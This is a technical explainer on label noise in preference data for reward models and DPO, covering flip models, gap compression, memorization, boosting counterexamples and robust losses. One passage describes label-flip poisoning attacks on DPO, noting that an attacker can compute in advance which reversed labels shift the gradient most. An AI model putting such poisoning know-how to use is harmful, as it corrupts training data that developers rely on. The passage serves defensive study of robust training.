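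A flip happens after the choice, for example when someone clicks the wrong button. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every recorded preference has the same probability ε of being the reverse of the true one. If an annotator prefers response A with probability p, the data record a preference for A with probability

q = (1 - ε)p + ε(1 - p) = ε + (1 - 2ε)p

The flip rate ε has to be below 1/2. At 1/2 the labels carry no information, and a rate of 0.9 with all the scores negated gives the same probabilities as a rate of 0.1.

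In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) consider a constant flip rate unrealistic because the chance of a mistake depends on what the annotator is reading. They keep the same formula but give each pair its own flip rate. A small model estimates that rate from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is to the language model, and how far apart the two scores are.

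It is rarely possible to tell from a single label whether it was flipped. With a flip rate of 10%, a label that contradicts the true gap has a 23% chance of being a flip at a gap of 1, 69% at a gap of 3 and 98% at a gap of 6. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that when flips are as common as correct labels, even someone who knew the true gap would misjudge whether a single label was flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), or 27% at a gap of 1. Finding every flip among n pairs requires gaps of about log n or more, which is about 11 for 80,000 pairs.

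Close comparisons determine the reward scale, and flipped labels there look just like ordinary disagreement, so they bias the scale without being detectable. For instance, Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is equally consistent with a typical reward gap of about 1.6 and no flips, and with a gap of about 2.5 and a 10% flip rate.

### How constant flips compress the gaps

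Take a model that can set each pair's gap freely, and suppose that each pair has enough labels for the recorded shares to match q. The opposing pushes then cancel where σ(Δ) = q, just as they did at a gap of 1 for a 73% preference, so the fitted gap is log[q/(1 - q)]. Writing Δ* for the true gap and putting p = σ(Δ*) into the formula for q gives

fitted gap = log[((1 - ε)e^Δ* + ε) / ((1 - ε) + εe^Δ*)]

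| True gap Δ* | Fitted gap, ε = 0.05 | Fitted gap, ε = 0.1 | Fitted gap, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 2.18 | 1.38 |
| Upper limit | 2.94 | 2.20 | 1.39 |

If ε, the fraction of labels flipped, is below 1/2, the probability q that a label favours A still rises with the true preference probability p, so the fitted reward gaps keep their order. The gaps do shrink, and none can exceed log[(1 - ε)/ε]. When ε = 0.1, this limit is log 9, because a tenth of the labels favour B even if everyone prefers A.

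Flipping labels at rate ε shrinks small score gaps to about 1 - 2ε of their true size and shrinks large gaps much more. With ε = 0.1, a gap of 1 loses 22% of its size and a gap of 6 loses 64%. Multiplying all the scores by a constant therefore can't undo this shrinkage, though it would undo the effect of an inconsistent annotator, who scales every gap by the same factor α. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives the probability that an annotator chooses the better response at a true gap of Δ as qσ(Δ) + (1 - q)σ(-Δ) for one who reports the right label with probability q, and σ(αΔ) for an inconsistent one. Pairs with large gaps can distinguish the two. At a true gap of 3, a flip rate of 0.1 and a scale of α = 0.61 both give the better response 86% of the labels. At a gap of 6, the flipping annotator picks the worse response 10% of the time and the inconsistent one 2.5% of the time.

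A real reward model can exceed the upper limit on some gaps because it gives each response one score and cannot set every gap separately. Suppose three responses have true scores of 6, 3 and 0, and annotators compare each pair equally often with a flip rate of 0.1. If the model could fit each gap separately, the compressed gaps would be 1.83 for each neighbouring pair and 2.18 for the outer pair, but the outer gap must equal the sum of the other two. The best fit spaces the scores 1.46 apart, so the outer gap is 2.92, above the limit of 2.20. The limit holds for response pairs that share no responses with other pairs, which is the usual case in preference data.

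### When the flip rate depends on the content

If some pairs have higher flip rates than others, the fitted rewards can put the responses in the wrong order. Suppose response A's true reward is 3 higher than B's and 1 higher than C's, so that C is better than B. If B is long and hard to judge, the flip rate might be 30% for A against B and 5% for A against C. The fitted gaps are then 0.76 and 0.89, which puts B above C. If annotators get one kind of pair wrong more than half the time, the fitted gap for those pairs has the wrong sign, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't correct it.

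Luo and colleagues measured this in simulations with 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons and a linear score. They trained with the plain logistic loss and recorded the angle between the fitted weights and the true ones. When flips depended on an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution, the angle was 16° at a flip rate of 10%, 37° at 30% and 58° at 40%, compared with 9° for correct labels. It averaged 34° over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

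In a similar simulation with random flips and normally distributed features, the average angle was 22°. In theory, random flips shorten the weight vector in this case without biasing its direction. But they also make the estimates less precise, because they weaken the signal without reducing the sampling noise. More data would remove this error, but not the error from content-dependent flips.

### Reversing a label changes the derivative by exactly 1

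Reversing a label always changes the derivative of the loss by the same amount, whatever the gap. With the original label the derivative is -σ(-Δ), and with the reversed label it is σ(Δ), where Δ is the gap under the original label in both cases:

σ(Δ) - [-σ(-Δ)] = σ(Δ) + σ(-Δ) = 1

At a gap of 6, a wrong label turns the pair's upward push of 0.002 into a downward push of 0.998. At a gap of -6, it turns an upward push of 0.998 into a downward push of 0.002. The size of the downward push divided by that of the upward push is e^Δ, the factor from *Patterning in Practice*, so this ratio varies enormously with the gap. The signed difference between the two pushes is 1 at every gap.

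Reversing a pair's label changes the gradient of its loss with respect to the model's parameters by ∇θ Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two responses' rewards. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, state this for log-linear DPO, in which each response has a fixed feature vector and its log-probability is linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. The change is then βv, where v is the difference between the two feature vectors. They credit the identity to an earlier paper on attacks. Because v is fixed, anyone with the data can calculate before training which reversed labels would shift the gradient most. An attacker can use this to choose which labels to reverse, and a defender can use it to give vulnerable pairs less weight.

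In a neural network, ∇θ Δ changes during training, so nobody can calculate in advance the full shift in the gradient that a reversed label causes. For the score layer, the size of this shift at any moment is the distance between the two responses' representations, so a reversed label shifts that layer's gradient more when the representations are farther apart.

The identity also gives the average effect of many flips. If a fraction ε of otherwise unanimous labels are reversed, the average upward push at any gap is

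σ(-Δ) - ε

Label smoothing with a target probability of 1 - ε gives exactly this gradient weight, so random flips act on average like unintended label smoothing.

### Ninety-five correct labels against five wrong ones

Suppose a reward model can detect only one feature of a response, such as whether it answers the question. In each of 100 preference pairs, only the better response has this feature, but 5 of the labels are wrong. The model must therefore give all 100 pairs the same reward gap between the better and the worse response. The table compares the gradients on this gap from the 95 correct labels and the 5 wrong ones.

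| Gap, better minus worse | Upward pull of 95 correct labels | Downward pull of 5 wrong labels | Wrong labels' share of total pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 25.5 | 3.7 | 13% |
| 2 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 28% |
| 2.94 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.71 | 4.91 | 74% |
| 6 | 0.23 | 4.99 | 96% |

At the start, every label has the same weight, so the ninety-five correct labels outweigh the five wrong ones and the reward gap grows. As the model learns, the correct labels' weights shrink while the wrong labels' weights approach 1. Their gradients cancel at a gap of log 19, or 2.94, where the model gives the better response a probability of 95%. At a gap of 4, the wrong labels would outweigh the correct ones almost three to one, and the gradient would reduce the gap.

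The upper limit on the gradient keeps the total pull of the five wrong labels from exceeding 5. They influence the fit because the total pull of the correct labels fades toward zero as the reward gap grows. With one wrong label in 100, the balance point rises to log 99, or 4.60, and with ten it falls to 2.20.

All of these fits rank every pair correctly. The gap of 2.94 is also correct if the five labels reflect real disagreement, but it is too small if they were misclicks. In that case, a language model trained on these scores has less incentive to answer the question than people's preferences justify. When the feature set is too limited in more complicated ways, wrong labels can also reverse rankings.

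### When the model can tell the pairs apart

A large network can detect more than one feature, so it can give the 100 pairs different gaps. In a simple version, each pair also has a private feature, as large as the shared one and absent from every other pair. The difference vectors are then linearly independent, so some setting of the weights fits all 100 labels, including the wrong ones.

The model still learns the shared feature first. At a gap of 0, the net push on that feature's weight is 45, because 95 labels each push it up by 0.5 and 5 each push it down by 0.5. The push on each private feature's weight is 0.5. The table shows gradient descent on the average loss with very small steps. All gaps are the better response's score minus the worse one's.

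| Training time t | Correctly labelled pairs | Mislabelled pairs | New pair with only the shared feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 450 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | -1.2 | 4.0 |

At t = 10, the model ranks even the mislabelled pairs correctly. Between t = 10 and t = 100, the gradient from each wrong label keeps acting on that pair's private feature, with a weight of about 0.9. The weight falls to 0.5 by about t = 450, when the pair's gap reaches 0 and the model begins to rank the pair according to its wrong label. After that, the gap keeps moving in the wrong direction.

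The gap on a new pair passes 2.94 and keeps growing, because the model fits the wrong labels with the private features, so those labels pull less on the shared feature. In this example, memorization does not harm predictions on new pairs, and it even undoes the compression. It does harm when the features a model uses to memorize labels also occur in new responses, which is likely when every response passes through the same network.

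### Early learning and memorization in experiments

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) proves that this sequence occurs in a linear classifier with the same logistic loss. The data form two clusters that are much wider than the distance between their centres, in a space with somewhat fewer dimensions than there are examples, and some of the labels are random. Early in training, the gradient points towards the correct separation because all the examples have similar weights and most labels are right. Accuracy on the mislabelled examples, judged by their true classes, rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%. Meanwhile, the weights of correctly labelled examples shrink and those of mislabelled ones grow. The classifier eventually memorizes every wrong label.

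Liu and colleagues saw the same sequence when they trained ResNet-34, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, the network at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled pictures and later switched to the wrong labels. To prevent this, they added a term to the loss that keeps the network's predictions close to a running average of its earlier ones. Accuracy rose from 81.9% to 89.2% at a noise rate of 40%, and from 53.8% to 73.9% at 80%. These gains suggest that the network had learned something useful before memorizing wrong labels made it less accurate.

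Networks sometimes fit wrong labels before correct ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, with some answers replaced by random ones. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the correct ones, with several optimizers. The same happened with a three-layer network trained on pictures of handwritten digits. Liu and Lu trained on the full dataset at every step, and they attribute this order to the larger gradient that each wrong label receives under those conditions. Stopping training early therefore does not always protect against wrong labels.

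Their networks had nevertheless learned the rule for addition. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, keeping only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights gave nearly perfect accuracy on new sums. The rule and the memorized errors coexisted, like the shared and private features in the example above.

Reward models also memorize their training data. *Command A* (2025), which describes the language model of that name, reports that the performance of its reward models collapsed in a second epoch on the same data. The developers trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on about 350,000 better ones. Even for their most reliable labels, they used a target of 0.999 instead of 1, which makes the best-fitting reward gap 6.9 instead of infinity.

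Luo and colleagues reversed known fractions of the labels in DPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With no added flips, a second epoch raised accuracy on clean test pairs from 64.7% to 66.7%. With 20% of the labels flipped, the second epoch lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 64.8%. Late memorization would produce this pattern, but the differences are small, and the second epoch improved the model's written answers at every flip rate.

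Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which pairs a reward model memorizes when nobody has deliberately added label errors. For each of two preference datasets, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 different subsets, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of 5. They measured how strongly a pair was memorized by how much more probability the model gave its label when trained on that pair than when trained without it.

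The models had learned to give higher scores to longer answers and to answers that comply with a request, so they had to memorize pairs in which someone preferred a brief answer or a refusal. A preference for a brief answer may be correct, so memorization is not a sign that a label is wrong. A pair that breaks a common pattern has a large gradient weight whether its label is a mistake or the pair is an informative exception.

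The pairs that people had rated furthest apart were also among the most memorized, which does not fit this account. One would expect a model to rank such easy pairs correctly without having seen them. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the loss rewards the model for widening the score gap even on pairs it already ranks correctly. On one of the two datasets, their training objective also used the size of the rating difference, which could contribute to the effect there, but they found the same pattern on the other dataset.

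Memorization also prevents estimating the flip rate from the training labels, because a model that fits every label contradicts none of them. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) therefore fits the rewards on one part of its comparisons and estimates the flip rate on another.

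## Whether a bounded gradient makes the loss robust to label noise

No pair's gradient weight exceeds 1, yet wrong labels still shrink the gaps, and flexible networks can end up memorizing them. Even so, it is natural to take the limit as a sign that the pairwise logistic loss can cope with noisy labels. The argument has three steps:

1. A pair's gradient weight is at most 1, however badly the model misranks the pair.
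2. Therefore no single pair can dominate training.
3. Therefore the loss is robust to wrong labels.

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, describe the same intuition about gradient clipping, that it should help because "one does not overly trust any single sample", but prove that clipping does not make a loss robust in general. The logistic loss does limit each pair's weight, but a pair with a very large representation distance can still dominate training. Even when no pair dominates, a few wrong labels can make the best-fitting model a poor one.

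### What "robust" means

"Robust" can mean that no single pair, even a badly mislabeled one, can change the gradient by more than a fixed amount. It can also mean that wrong labels don't make the best fit less accurate.

*The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021), following a 2015 paper by van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, defines robustness of the best fit for a loss together with a class of models. The definition compares the model in the class that has the lowest expected loss on correct labels with the one that has the lowest expected loss after each label is flipped with probability ε. The loss is robust for this class if the two models are equally accurate on the correct labels, for every distribution of the data and every ε below 1/2.

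This definition depends only on the ranking. Flipping labels at a constant rate shrinks the reward gaps fitted with the logistic loss, but the loss still counts as robust as long as every pair stays in the right order. Robustness also does not guarantee accuracy, since the models trained on clean and noisy labels can be equally bad and still satisfy the definition.

### What the limit on the weight achieves

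The bound on the gradient helps. With the exponential loss, one badly misranked pair can outweigh hundreds of pairs in which the model scores both responses equally, while with the logistic loss it counts for less than two of them.

Research on boosting has tested this difference. A boosting algorithm builds a classifier as a weighted sum of simple rules, adjusting one rule's weight at a time to reduce a loss. AdaBoost uses the exponential loss and LogitBoost the logistic loss. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) concludes that LogitBoost is much more robust to label noise than AdaBoost, because its loss on a badly misclassified example grows only about linearly. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) reports that LogitBoost still fails at high noise levels.

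In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (2009), Long and Servedio compared three boosting algorithms on 100 artificial datasets designed to mislead them, with 10% of the labels flipped. A majority vote over the 21 features would have matched every original label. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss gives a misclassified example no more weight than one on the decision boundary. Limiting the weight reduced the error only slightly.

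### How a few pairs can dominate anyway

The gradient for the score layer has size σ(-Δ) × d, and the loss does not limit the representation distance d. Menon and colleagues tested the effect of extreme examples on a classifier with a single weight θ that scores a point x as θx. Their data were 5,000 positive points centred on 1, 5,000 negative points centred on -1, and 50 outliers about 200 units from zero, on the wrong side for their labels.

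At θ = 0, every example has a gradient weight of 0.5. The 10,000 ordinary points push θ up with a total force of 10,000 × 0.5 × 1 = 5,000, and the outliers push it down with 50 × 0.5 × 200 = 5,000. The two forces cancel, so the best θ is 0 and the classifier gives every point the same score. Half a percent of the data has made it useless, although no example's weight exceeds 1. (The paper gives the best θ without the outliers as infinite. With the spread it states for the ordinary points, some of them overlap and the best value is about 2.)

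Clipping each pair's full gradient would largely solve this problem, but not the next one, in which the damage doesn't depend on outliers.

### Long and Servedio's four examples

The main theorem in Long and Servedio's 2009 paper covers convex, smooth losses that fall towards zero as the gap grows, including the logistic loss. For any such loss and any flip rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a dataset that a linear score can classify perfectly, but on which minimising the loss with labels flipped at that rate gives chance accuracy.

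The dataset has four examples with two features each. All have positive labels, and the classifier has no constant term, so each example can stand for the difference vector h_chosen - h_rejected of a preference pair. The vectors are (1, 0), (γ, 5γ) and two copies of (γ, -γ), where γ is a small positive number. The paper calls these the large-margin example, the "puller" and the "penalizers". The weights w = (1, 0) rank all four pairs correctly.

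With a flip rate of 20% and γ = 1/24, the value Menon and colleagues used, the expected logistic loss is lowest at about w = (1.60, 3.16). The table compares the resulting gaps with those of a model that can set each gap separately.

| Pair | Difference vector | Gap if set separately | Gap with the best linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | (1, 0) | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| Puller | (0.042, 0.208) | 1.39 | 0.72 |
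| Penalizer (two copies) | (0.042, -0.042) | 1.39 | -0.06 |

The large-margin pair keeps the first weight near 1.39, because its flipped labels add a high loss when its gap is far above that value. A first weight of 1.39 gives the other pairs gaps of only 0.06. To raise the puller's gap, the model has to increase the second weight, which lowers the penalizers' gaps. The puller's second component is five times as large in magnitude as each penalizer's, so increasing the second weight keeps lowering the total loss until both penalizers have negative gaps, which puts half the pairs in the wrong order.

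With correct labels, the first weight could keep growing until all four gaps were large. Flipped labels on the easiest pair prevent this, even though no pair has an unusual weight.

In this dataset, flipped labels cause misranking only when γ is small enough for the flip rate. With γ = 1/24, the best fit ranks all four pairs correctly at flip rates below about 5%. A smaller γ lowers this threshold, and at γ = 0.005 a flip rate of 1% is enough to make the best fit misrank the penalizers.

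Long and Servedio also prove that stopping early does not prevent boosting from failing. They rotate the data so that the algorithm reaches the bad solution in its first round. On these four pairs, however, ordinary gradient descent starting from zero weights takes its first step in the direction (1.125, 0.125), which ranks all four correctly, so stopping early would work. Long and Servedio use another dataset to show that a fixed limit on the total size of the weights does not prevent boosting from failing either.

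### Whether the linear score is to blame

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) reply to Long and Servedio in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*. They argue that the linear model class caused the failure, not the convex loss or the boosting algorithm. An earlier version, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), describes a boosting algorithm that follows the same general scheme but can also train decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. On Long and Servedio's data, with the logistic loss and three others, linear models fell to chance accuracy once γ was small enough, while trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers always reached the best possible predictions.

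A tree succeeds because it can fit a separate value for each group of examples, and random flips at a rate below 1/2 do not change a group's majority label. These data are also easy for a tree, since one with no splits can predict "positive" every time. A reward model cannot do this, because a constant cancels in the gap between the two rewards. The nearest-neighbour classifier is a closer comparison, as it fits each distinct example separately.

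Long and Servedio had themselves noted that the failure depends on linear scores, which force a choice between many errors with small loss and a few with large loss. The disagreement is therefore more about which part of the system to change than about the mathematics.

Flipped labels can reverse a large network's rankings, as they do in the four-example dataset, if developers train only the score layer or if the network has not yet learned features that separate the pairs. A network that can set each gap freely avoids this, but Mansour and colleagues assume that training covers every possible example, with correct and flipped copies of each in the right proportion. Most preference pairs have only one label, so a network flexible enough to avoid these reversals can also memorize the wrong labels.

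### What flips add to the loss

One formula shows which losses keep the same best fit. Let Δ be the gap under the correct label. With probability ε the label is flipped and the loss is L(-Δ) instead of L(Δ), so the expected loss is

(1 - ε)L(Δ) + εL(-Δ) = (1 - 2ε)L(Δ) + ε[L(Δ) + L(-Δ)]

The first term on the right is the loss on correct labels multiplied by a constant, which does not change the best fit. Only the sum L(Δ) + L(-Δ) can change it. A loss is symmetric if this sum is the same at every gap. Label flips then add only a constant, so the same model has the lowest expected loss with and without them.

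The logistic loss fails this test. Its values under the two possible labels add up to 1.39 at a gap of 0 and 4.04 at a gap of 4, and for large gaps the sum is close to the size of the gap. Random label flips therefore act like a penalty on large gaps, of about ε per unit of gap. In the four-example dataset, this penalty falls mainly on the large-margin pair.

A convex loss can be symmetric only if it is a straight line. Symmetry means that L(Δ) = K - L(-Δ) for some constant K. If L is convex, the right-hand side is concave, and only a straight line is both convex and concave. The standard example is the unhinged loss, 1 - Δ, whose weight is 1 at every gap. If the length of w is limited, the w that minimises this loss points in the direction of the average difference vector. Random flips shorten this average without changing its direction.

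Long and Servedio's 2021 paper shows that a loss with this kind of robustness can still rank pairs badly. Suppose that a quarter of the pairs have the difference vector (1, 0), a quarter have roughly (0.05, 1) and half have (0.05, -0.10). The weights (1, 0) rank them all correctly. Minimizing the unhinged loss instead gives weights proportional to the average vector, about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the last group a gap of -0.006. The long vectors dominate the average, so the loss ranks half the pairs in the wrong order even when every label is correct. It is robust here only in that label flips can't make its ranking any worse.

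The sigmoid loss, σ(-Δ), and the ramp loss are both bounded and symmetric without having a constant weight. The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 at a gap of -1 to 0 at a gap of 1 and is flat on either side. For both losses, the values at Δ and -Δ add up to 1. On the four-example dataset, scaling up the weights (1, 0) brings the sigmoid loss on correct labels towards zero, so no other direction does better, with or without flips. But neither loss is convex, so gradient descent may not find the best solution.

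### Clipping the whole derivative or only the logarithm's part

Menon and colleagues asked whether a stricter limit on the gradient would make the logistic loss robust. Capping the gradient weight at a threshold τ below 1 is equivalent to replacing the loss with a straight line wherever the weight would exceed τ. They call the result a Huberised loss, after Peter Huber's similar loss for regression.

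The Huberised loss is still convex and falls towards zero, so Long and Servedio's theorem applies to it. Menon and colleagues' Proposition 4 states that, for any threshold, there are separable data on which random label flips make the linear classifier with the lowest loss no better than random guessing. Lowering the limit on the gradient's size does not help, because the sum L(Δ) + L(-Δ) still grows without bound.

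Their alternative, partial Huberisation, clips only part of the derivative. It caps the logarithm's factor, 1/σ(Δ), at a threshold τ above 1 and leaves the slope of the sigmoid alone. Wherever the model gives the label a probability below 1/τ, the loss becomes

1 + log τ - τσ(Δ)

This loss never exceeds 1 + log τ, and its gradient approaches zero when the model confidently disagrees with the label. With τ = 10, a pair with a gap of -6 has a gradient weight of 0.025, compared with 0.998 under the logistic loss.

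Proposition 7 guarantees that, under random flips, the model that is best on correct labels has an expected loss at most a constant C above the minimum. The formula for flips gives C as the flip rate times the range of the sum L(Δ) + L(-Δ). For τ = 2, the sum lies between 1.39 and 1.69, so C is 0.31 times the flip rate, or 0.06 at a rate of 20%. For τ = 10, the sum can reach 3.30, and C rises to 0.38 at the same 20% rate. The plain logistic loss has no such constant. This guarantee is weaker than robustness as defined above, because it limits a difference in loss but does not rule out errors in the ranking.

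In 2021, Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy repeated the experiments in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*. On a version of Long and Servedio's data with some random scatter, they could not exactly match the original results at the stated flip rate of 45%. At 20%, the logistic and Huberised losses did no better than chance, while the partially Huberised loss classified everything correctly. They learned from the original team that the published thresholds for this test were wrong. The printed cap of 1 would have left the logistic loss unchanged.

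Both teams trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced by other classes chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Loss | Experiment | No flips | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Original | 92.4 | 72.4 | 61.4 | 40.6 |
| Cross-entropy | Replication | 95.8 | 84.0 | 67.8 | 44.0 |
| With batch clipping | Original | 88.3 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 44.2 |
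| With batch clipping | Replication | 89.3 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 67.6 |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 2 | Original | 91.6 | 88.6 | 83.6 | 72.2 |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 2 | Replication | 94.8 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 73.2 |

(With ten classes, the correct class is still the most common label at a flip rate of 60%.)

Partial Huberisation clearly helped in both experiments. The replication's results for batch clipping are more surprising, because it raised accuracy from 44.0% to 67.6% at the highest flip rate even though it has no robustness guarantee. Menon and colleagues did expect nonlinear models to do better than the worst case in their theorem.

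Other datasets gave less support. On handwritten digits, Mizrahi and colleagues reached 98.0% with plain cross-entropy at a flip rate of 60%, which left little room for improvement. The original experiment had reached only 91.1% with the same loss and flip rate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, partially Huberised cross-entropy with the original threshold of 10 did worse than plain cross-entropy at every flip rate. With a threshold of 50, it matched plain cross-entropy when no labels were flipped and did 3 to 4 points better at flip rates of 20% and 40%.

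### Symmetric losses on preference pairs

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies symmetric losses to reward models and to DPO. It allows for one-sided noise, in which the flip rate depends on whether the better response is listed first or second.

One-sided noise can reduce to ordinary label flips because swapping the two responses and reversing the label leaves a pair's loss unchanged. In one example, the better response comes first in 80% of the pairs. Annotators label all of those pairs correctly but get half of the others wrong. If a random half of all pairs are swapped and their labels reversed, the losses stay the same, but the flip rate becomes 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% whether the better response comes first or second.

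This argument relies on an unstated assumption that the better response is equally likely to come first in every kind of pair. The assumption is reasonable if annotators tend to pick whatever they read first and the order is random. It fails for one of the paper's own examples, an annotator who favours GPT-4 over an older model regardless of quality. Suppose that GPT-4's response always comes first, and that the annotator wrongly records a win for it in 40% of the comparisons it should lose. An older model's response that people prefer 55% of the time then wins only 33% of the recorded comparisons. A reward model trained with any of these losses would learn the wrong order.

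When the reduction is valid, a symmetric loss ranks any two reward functions in the same order whether the labels are noisy or correct. Nishimori and colleagues also prove that the best-fitting reward function ranks all responses correctly if the model can represent any reward function and the data cover every pair. If the ranking is correct, the optimal language model in reinforcement learning earns more true reward, on average, than the model it started from.

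The ranking result holds for every "classification-calibrated" loss, including the logistic loss. The best-fitting gap for such a loss always has the sign of the majority preference. Flipping labels at a constant rate doesn't change the majority preference, so with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the logistic loss would also produce the right ranking. Symmetric losses can have an advantage only when the model or the data are limited.

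Their first experiment used a limited set of 10,000 training pairs, built from pictures of handwritten digits. They used the digit as the true reward and drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model. They then flipped some of the labels and trained a small network for 100 epochs. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test pairs in which the network scored the larger digit higher, averaged over five runs.

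| Flip rate | Logistic | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 77.7 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 76.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 74.0 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 70.0 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 61.6 |

The sigmoid and ramp losses did far better with noisy labels. They did slightly better even without added flips, perhaps because about 9% of the labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model already favour the smaller digit. The unhinged loss started with much lower accuracy, though its accuracy fell little at first, which fits Long and Servedio's warning about this loss.

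Memorization probably explains much of the logistic loss's decline. A network trained for a hundred epochs has time to fit individual labels, and the logistic loss's gradient stays large for every label that contradicts the scores. Reward models usually train for about one epoch, so the difference may be smaller for them.

The language-model tests were closer to normal practice. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from either Anthropic's HH dialogue dataset or UltraFeedback, a set of AI-rated responses. They used DPO's scores and varied the loss. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the trained model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. The table gives the win rates in percent.

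| Dataset and loss | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, logistic (plain DPO) | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| HH, sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| HH, ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| UltraFeedback, logistic (plain DPO) | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| UltraFeedback, sigmoid | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |
| UltraFeedback, ramp | 61.2 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 59.5 |

The sigmoid loss beat plain DPO in every column, but much of its lead was present without added label flips. On UltraFeedback, it led by 3.0 points without added flips and by 5.2 points at a flip rate of 40%. Noise already in the datasets could explain the initial lead. The settings could also explain it, because all the losses used the same learning rate and β even though their gradients differ in size. The ten random seeds varied only the generated answers, so the results do not show how much separate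 training runs would differ.

The guarantees also assume that the flip rate does not depend on the responses, but Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar responses than clearly different ones.

### The cost in calibrated probabilities

A symmetric loss can preserve the ranking, but its gaps no longer measure how strong a preference is. Suppose that a share p of annotators prefer response A to response B, and let Δ be A's score minus B's. The expected sigmoid loss is

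pσ(-Δ) + (1 - p)σ(Δ) = p - (2p - 1)σ(Δ)

For any p above 1/2, this expected loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer A. With the logistic loss, the best-fitting gaps are 0.04 and 4.6 respectively. The ramp loss has a finite solution, but every gap of at least 1 fits equally well.

The same property makes the sigmoid loss both robust and uninformative about the strength of preferences. A loss whose best fit ignores flipped labels must also ignore genuine minority preferences, because the two look the same in the data. Conflicting labels also no longer stop the reward gaps from growing. This is harmless when picking the best of several responses, but in reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, it deprives the language model of information about how much better one response is than another.

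## Changing the loss to limit the effect of wrong labels

Symmetric losses resist flipped labels but no longer measure how strong a preference is. Other changes to the loss keep the Bradley–Terry probabilities and add an assumption about how often labels are wrong. The numbers below assume a flip rate of ε = 0.05, and the losses differ more from one another as ε rises. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise levels of 20% to 40% in preference data, although these figures may include ordinary disagreement.

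### Allowing for random answers

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the Bradley–Terry formula for their video-clip comparisons. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because the chance of a human error does not fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. Half of all random answers happen to match the person's real preference, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%. The probability of a label becomes

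P = 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05

and the loss is -log P. Since P never falls below 0.05, the loss never exceeds 3.0. Differentiating it gives the gradient weight:

weight = 0.9σ(Δ)σ(-Δ) / (0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05)

This is 0.45 at a gap of 0 and 0.002 at a gap of 6, much like the plain loss. At a gap of -6 it is only 0.043, compared with 0.998 for the plain loss. Splitting the formula into two factors shows why:

weight = σ(-Δ) × [0.9σ(Δ) / (0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05)]

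The first factor is the plain weight. The second, from Bayes' rule, is the probability that the annotator was not answering at random, given the recorded choice. At a gap of -6 this probability is 4%, so the label has little effect. The product of the two factors peaks at 0.63, at a gap of about -1.5.

Flipped labels shrink the reward gap, and this loss also corrects for this. In the example of 100 pairs with one shared feature, the best gap with ten wrong labels is 2.2 under the plain loss and 2.8 under this one. With five wrong labels, this loss has no finite best gap, because the assumed rate of random answers already accounts for all five.

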